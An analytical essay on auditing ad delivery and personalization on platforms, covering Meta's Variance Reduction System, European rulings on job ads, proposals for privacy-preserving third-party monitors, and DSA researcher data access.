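Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department in June 2022 provides such a baseline. It partially tests whether aggregate measurement can work on a real platform, though it predates both versions of the article and does not apply the article's proposal. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum then allowed under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the people who see a housing ad more closely resemble the people who could have seen it. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

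Imana and colleagues explain how it works. The VRS applies once an advertiser declares that an ad is for housing, a job or credit. The "eligible audience" is everyone who fits the targeting criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past thirty days. From a sample of these people, the system calculates what share of all their ad impressions in that period went to each group. (An impression is one showing of one ad.) As the ad runs, the system calculates each group's share of the ad's own impressions and compares the two sets of shares:

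variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose Black users account for 20 per cent of eligible impressions, Hispanic users for 20, White users for 55 and others for 5, while the ad's impressions are split 12, 18, 65 and 5, in the same order. The differences are 8, 2, 10 and 0, which add up to 20. The variance is half that sum, or 10 per cent, meaning that a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to go to different groups to match the baseline.

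When the variance is too high, the system changes the advertiser's bids. In the earlier example, raising the bid for the woman by 60 per cent lifts the ad's score in her auction from 0.15 to 0.21, enough to beat the rival's 0.20. A machine-learning model determines whether to raise or lower a bid. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad, but not that person's race or gender. The system then measures the variance again and adjusts the bids again if needed.

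Meta takes gender from users' profiles but has to estimate race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and ZIP code into a probability for each racial group, and it assigns the person to a group if the probability passes 50 per cent. Meta therefore uses ZIP codes to check these ads, although advertisers may no longer use them for targeting. Errors in the estimates can make disparities look smaller than they are. To protect privacy, Meta adds random noise to the counts for each group before it calculates the variance, and further noise to the figures it reports.

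Those figures go to Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each housing ad with at least 300 impressions and checked the results against agreed targets. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, for instance, 91.7 per cent had to have a variance of no more than 10 per cent by gender, and 81 per cent had to meet the same limit by estimated race. Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic but could do little to check the data, because it couldn't look inside Meta's systems and ran no ads of its own. It also didn't know how much noise Meta had added. Imana and colleagues doubt that noise is needed to protect the race estimates from an auditor, since anyone with a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate.

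### Outside tests of the system

Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the first independent test. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads at $20 an ad. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. In each pair they declared one ad as a housing ad, which switched the VRS on, and left the other undeclared. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records and balanced them by race and gender.

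Without the VRS, all 18 ads that the researchers tested for race had a variance above 10 per cent. With it, all 18 fell below 10 per cent, and 15 fell below 5. There was less to correct by gender, since 15 of the 18 ads were already under 5 per cent without the VRS. These results are encouraging, but the method makes the VRS look slightly more effective than it is. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of the ads that had the VRS on, and those ads were bound to lie fairly close to their own average. A separate check supports the estimate. The researchers worked out how many people in each group Meta had matched to accounts, and 43 per cent were Black, compared with 42 per cent in the estimated baseline.

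The VRS narrowed the gap, but ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average with it on, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less often, so the system had narrowed the gap partly by showing the ad less to everyone. This reduction isn't inevitable, since the researchers reached more people in every group than the VRS did when they split the $20 equally among four separate ads for Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

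Meta's voluntary extension of the VRS to job and credit ads had much less effect. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the VRS, 43 to 44 per cent when the ad was declared as housing, and 55 to 60 per cent when it was declared as a job or credit ad. The settlement set no targets for jobs or credit, and Meta hasn't published any of its own.

The housing targets have their own weaknesses. They count impressions rather than people, so an ad that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times would count as balanced. They also weight all ads above the minimum size equally. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19 per cent accounted for 78.9 per cent of impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though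 there is no evidence that it did. Because the baseline starts from the advertiser's targeting, the VRS would preserve the skew of an ad aimed at a mostly White area.

When the two sides agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. In May of that year, *Into the Unknown* (2026) still described the VRS as in operation. Some restrictions on advertisers of housing and jobs stayed in place after that date. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, found only two changed sentences in Meta's page on these ads between 28 June and 1 August. Its entry *Special Ad Category Self-Identification* records that advertisers must still declare these ads and use limited targeting. Neither rule requires Meta to keep correcting delivery or to report on it, and it is unclear whether Meta still does either.

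### European findings on job ads

The advocacy group Global Witness tested Facebook's job ads in six countries, including the Netherlands, France and India. Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found, in an opinion that MediaLaws summarizes, that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute held Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion that year, according to RAIBL's *French watchdog challenges meta's job ad algorithm*.

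The Dutch opinion isn't binding, but its reasoning is relevant to the shortage of evidence. A fuller version of the news report, carried by KVIA, says Meta lost because it failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. Under European equality law, a complainant must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then disprove it. Outsiders with a few test ads can meet that first requirement without seeing the platform's data.

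## The proposal for outside monitoring, and attempts at it

Researchers who buy test ads can learn how a platform delivers those ads, but only while they keep paying. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want a permanent view of everything a platform shows. Under their proposal, a trusted third party would continuously see how the outgoing vector correlates with the incoming one across a large, representative population. They call this a collective perspective.

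The monitor would need both vectors because a count of how often an ad appeared, without the viewers' traits, can't show whom the platform left out. It would have to keep measuring because algorithms change and some harms, such as a feed that grows steadily more extreme, show up only over time. Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett think a useful sample could range from dozens of people to hundreds of thousands. Detecting subtle harms, studying small groups and asking many questions at once all require larger samples.

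They also want the monitor to know where the data behind a personalized item came from. A law might let platforms use what a user has told them about herself but not what they have inferred. Correlations alone couldn't reveal a breach of that rule. If an ad for retirement flats reaches mostly people over sixty, the pattern looks the same whether those people entered their birthdays or the platform guessed their age from their taste in music. Someone would have to inspect the platform's records or run an experiment. The authors also hope to learn how much personalization adds to the spread of incendiary content, but correlations alone couldn't show this either, because people who seek out such content would see more of it in almost any feed.

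### Who would run the monitor

Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett don't want platforms to do the monitoring, because they consider platforms' incentives too far from the public's. They leave most of the rest of the design open. The monitor could be a government body, a heavily regulated private company or non-profit, or a data cooperative. It could get its data from users, from platforms, or by acting as an intermediary between them. Academics with approved projects might query the monitor, as might journalists, and both could uncover harms that no law yet forbids. An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could take action itself when it found illegal personalization.

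Whatever form the monitor took, legislation would have to make platforms cooperate with it. One option is to give users a right to install software that reports what they see, even where terms of service forbid it. The law would also restrict what the monitor could share, including anything derived from the data, and require it to use modern cryptographic and statistical methods to gather as little sensitive information as possible. Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett cite the draft EU Data Governance Act as a model, because it requires data intermediaries to stay neutral and gives them a fiduciary duty to the people whose data they handle. The restriction on sharing would need a careful exception for research, since every answer to a researcher's question is derived from the data.

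A government might also restrict the methods a public monitor can use. On 4 June 2026, the US Commerce Department banned "noise infusion", a class of techniques that includes differential privacy, from all data products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), the order took effect at once, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical experts. The department prefers coarsening, or publishing broader categories, and says this will maintain public confidence. John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the Census Bureau, said in NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that coarsening was certain to reduce detail drastically. The order doesn't cover the Federal Trade Commission, but a similar one would make it harder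 for a monitor to detect discrimination, because merging small groups into larger ones can hide the gaps between them.

### Privacy and sample size

A monitoring body that linked people's traits to everything they saw would hold a dangerous new concentration of data. Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett reply that such a body often needs only totals, and they suggest two techniques for calculating them without collecting readable individual records.

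With local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise before it sends anything. Suppose the monitor asks whether a user saw a certain job ad. Her phone sends the true answer with probability 0.73 and the opposite answer otherwise. Nobody can tell whether her "yes" is real, but because the monitor knows how often phones lie, it can estimate the true rate for a large group. The probability comes from a privacy parameter called epsilon (ε):

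probability of a true answer = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1 this is 0.73. Someone who saw the ad is then at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to give any particular reply as someone who didn't. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accuracy.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose an ad reaches 10 per cent of one group and 8 per cent of another. The monitor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this one. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly:

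n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who report seeing the ad. With honest answers, they are 0.10 and 0.08, and n is about 3,200. With answers randomized at ε = 1, the expected shares become 0.315 and 0.306. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.92, and n rises to about 39,000.

The monitor needs a larger sample when one group is small. If the group that sees the ad less often makes up 2 per cent of the population, a random sample would need about 74,000 people with honest answers, or about a million with randomized ones. These figures assume that the monitor already knows who belongs to which group. If phones randomized that answer too, the monitor would need still more people.

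The other technique, secure multiparty computation, splits the work among several organizations so that none of them sees the data. Suppose three organizations each run a server, and a phone needs to report a 1 for "yes". It sends 417 to one server, 802 to another and 782 to the third. These add up to 2,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. The phone picks the first two numbers at random and chooses the third to give the right remainder, so the numbers on any two servers together reveal nothing about the answer. Each server adds up the numbers it received from all the phones and publishes its total. Adding these totals and taking the remainder again gives the number of people who said yes (as long as fewer than 1,000 did; a real system would divide by a larger number). If all three organizations colluded, they could reconstruct every answer. More elaborate protocols also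 detect a server that breaks the rules.

Even when the computation is secret, the final total can reveal something about a person, for example if everyone in a group said yes. The servers can deal with this by jointly adding noise to the total. In the job ad example, doing so at ε = 1 would raise the number of people needed by less than 1 per cent, because noise added once is small compared with the ordinary chance variation in a sample of thousands. The article presents both techniques as useful, but for a monitor looking for small differences, computation shared among several bodies needs far fewer people. It also requires organizations that the public trusts not to collude.

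### Whether measurement uses up privacy

Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett propose continuous measurement, but their later work suggests a problem with it. In *On the Rival Nature of Data Use in the Context of Privacy*, Gordon-Tapiero, Saad and colleagues argue that data use should count as rival wherever privacy is at stake, although economists usually call data non-rival because one person's use leaves it intact for everyone else. Each answer to a query reveals something about the people in a dataset, and enough answers will eventually expose them, whatever technique protects each answer. The argument builds partly on Gordon-Tapiero, Ligett and Nissim's *On the Rival Nature of Data* (2025). Gordon-Tapiero, Saad and colleagues propose a shared privacy budget, which caps the total privacy loss by limiting the number of queries, their accuracy, or both. In *Navigating the Data Use & Privacy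 Tradeoff* (2026), Gordon-Tapiero, Ligett and colleagues add that appointed curators should allocate the budget among users and enforce it.

The 2023 article's design recommendations don't mention such a budget, which would constrain a monitor that served researchers, journalists and agencies at once. If each person has a total budget of ε = 1, dividing it equally among ten questions like the one about the job ad leaves 0.1 for each. Each question would then need about 3.9 million people per group if noise is added on every phone, or about 4,800 per group if noise is added only to the totals.

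Each person in the data has their own budget, so a monitor could ask new people each month and use each person's budget only once. That would work for tracking discrimination in job ads, but not for finding out whether individual feeds become more extreme, which requires following the same people. Gordon-Tapiero, Saad and colleagues also recommend synthetic data, artificial records that reproduce the patterns in real ones and can be reused by anyone without further loss of privacy. But last year's synthetic records can't show what a platform is doing now, and making new ones uses more of the budget.

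Choosing the size of the budget is a matter of judgement. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) defends ε as a standard way to communicate the strength of a guarantee, but warns that fixating on particular values harms research and discourages potential adopters.

### Volunteers' browsers

Mozilla Rally was the closest thing to the proposal that the authors found. Firefox users could volunteer facts about themselves, let Mozilla record which pages they visited and for how long, and choose which approved studies received the data. Because Rally captured both vectors, the authors thought it could provide a collective perspective if enough people joined, but they regretted its lack of formal privacy guarantees. A browser also can't record what happens in phone apps, where many people read their feeds.

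Volunteers are also rarely representative, which can create false patterns as well as hide real ones. Suppose an ad reaches 12 per cent of adults under forty and 6 per cent of older ones, regardless of race. Black and White users have the same mix of ages, but 80 per cent of the Black volunteers are under forty, compared with half of the White volunteers. In the panel, the ad would reach 10.8 per cent of Black people and 9 per cent of White people, although the platform treats them alike. Adjusting for age would remove the gap, but researchers can adjust only for traits they have recorded. The authors insist on a representative population but do not explain how to get one from volunteers. Paying people to take part, as the researchers who recruited almost 5,000 X users did, helps but still leaves out those who refuse.

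Platforms can also shut such projects down. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of three New York University researchers who were studying political ads, saying that automated collection violated its terms and put privacy at risk. The group AlgorithmWatch abandoned a project that monitored Instagram after what it described as threats from Facebook. These episodes are a strong argument for giving users a legal right to install monitoring software.

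### The American bill and free speech

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar proposed in December 2021, would have obtained data directly from the platforms. Researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have to supply the data for those it approved. The Federal Trade Commission could also require platforms to disclose certain data on an ongoing basis, without a researcher's request, which is closer to the continuous view the authors want. Researchers would have to show the commission their results before publishing, so it could check for private or commercially confidential information. This would protect users, but it would also let a government agency delay findings. The version the article discusses expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

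The article does not address the First Amendment challenge that an American law of this kind would face. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed from other people's posts. A company could therefore argue that having to disclose the details of its selections burdens its speech, much as having to explain editorial choices to the state would burden a newspaper's.

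The objection is strongest when a law makes a platform describe its own feed in terms the government chooses, such as how much "polarizing" content it promoted. It is weaker against a required count of how many men and women received a job ad, because the count is factual and discrimination in such ads is already illegal. If users report what appeared on their own screens through software, the platform discloses nothing, though it might still object to losing the right to block that software.

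*Platform Unions* (Garden, 2024) cites a precedent that gives Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett some support. In 1937 the Supreme Court rejected the Associated Press's argument that federal labour law violated its freedom of speech, even though distributing news was its business. But that law applied to employers generally, whereas a monitoring law would single out companies for the way they select content.

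### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Europe has gone furthest toward outside monitoring. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data that the largest platforms don't publish, so that they can study "systemic risks", which include discrimination and harm to elections. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues objected that the draft act would not make platforms disclose key facts about the users who saw an ad, so researchers would have been unable to link ads to the kinds of people who saw them.

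The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), largely meet that objection. Their examples of what researchers may request include users' profiles and networks, the content each user was shown, how they engaged with it, and the data that a platform used to personalize recommendations. A researcher could ask for the profiles of the people who saw the warehouse ad in Lyon and find the nine-to-one split that the public ad repository doesn't show. The examples also include the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which compare versions of a feature on different users. This goes further than the collective perspective, because experiments, unlike correlations, can show what a ranking system caused.

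The rules took effect on 29 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported. A researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose her funding. She applies through an online portal to a national regulator, which decides whether the data are necessary and proportionate for her project and how she may access them. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure environment that the data never leave. If the application passes, the regulator where the platform is established sends the platform a formal request. The platform may ask for changes, but commercial interests are not an automatic ground for refusal.

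This still falls short of continuous monitoring, because access lasts for one project and is used to answer that project's question. A platform can also object that the requested data do not exist. For example, a platform that has never recorded users' race has no records of it to hand over, even if its algorithm sorts people by proxies for race.

Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this a "data standoff" and argues that the final rules left it unresolved. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues need not be complete, and the law doesn't define "data". According to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), platforms exploit the missing definition by offering aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. Aggregated data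 would suit the collective perspective well enough if the platform didn't choose the categories, but someone studying how a video persuades teenagers to diet needs the video itself.

Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that Katrin Weller, of the German social science institute GESIS, described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect in a September keynote. The number of services it covers is growing. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

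### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The main enforcement cases so far concern a simpler duty in Article 40, which is to let researchers collect data that are already public. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to do this. According to Bellissens, X had stopped researchers from accessing the data independently and put obstacles in the way of those who applied. X had 90 working days to submit a plan to fix this. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out. The deadline is therefore in January 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation.

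In October 2025, the European Commission announced that TikTok and Meta appeared to be giving researchers inadequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The same announcement covered complaints about how Meta lets users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Meta settled those complaints on 30 November 2026 with legally binding promises, which it must carry out within four months. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention access for researchers.

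If platforms resist sharing public posts, they will probably resist harder when researchers ask for individual browsing histories. But Europe has a regulator that, unlike a volunteer panel, can impose heavy fines.

### Power to act on what the monitor finds

Because a monitor could document a harm for years without anyone acting on it, Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett say that legislation should provide ways to enforce as well as to observe. The monitor might have enforcement powers or pass its evidence to an agency that has them. Lawmakers could require platforms to flag, demote or block content personalized in harmful ways, with civil or even criminal penalties. Users could also apply pressure, for example if a group that didn't want gender stereotypes in its feeds could see whether a platform complied. These measures work best where a law already exists, as with housing ads. For polarization,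 a legislature would first have to agree on how much is too much, a question that better measurements won't settle.

Viljoen would go further and give the public a say in what data platforms collect. In *Platform Unions*, Charlotte Garden, a professor of labour law, proposes giving users bargaining power. She argues that most individual users have no influence over a platform, but that their combined use is enormously valuable to it, as workers' labour is to an employer. An elected union would negotiate over data collection, moderation and the curation of feeds, and then check that the platform kept to the agreement. As in labour law, the union could demand certain information from the platform, so it would have some of the monitor's knowledge as well as bargaining power that the monitor lacks.

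Size is one difficulty for a union of Facebook users. The American Postal Workers Union represents about 200,000 people, while Facebook had 196 million daily users in the United States and Canada in 2022. These users have little reason to feel solidarity with one another, and Garden worries that a small, determined faction could capture a union whose members were mostly passive. She would make representation the default, or preferably compulsory, so that users could bargain without first winning an election against the platform. She concedes that the idea is not politically feasible today and that First Amendment objections would have a good chance of success.

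Like a data cooperative, a union would answer to its members and not to outsiders affected by their data. Even among members, a majority satisfied with their own feeds might not bargain over job ads that a minority never sees.
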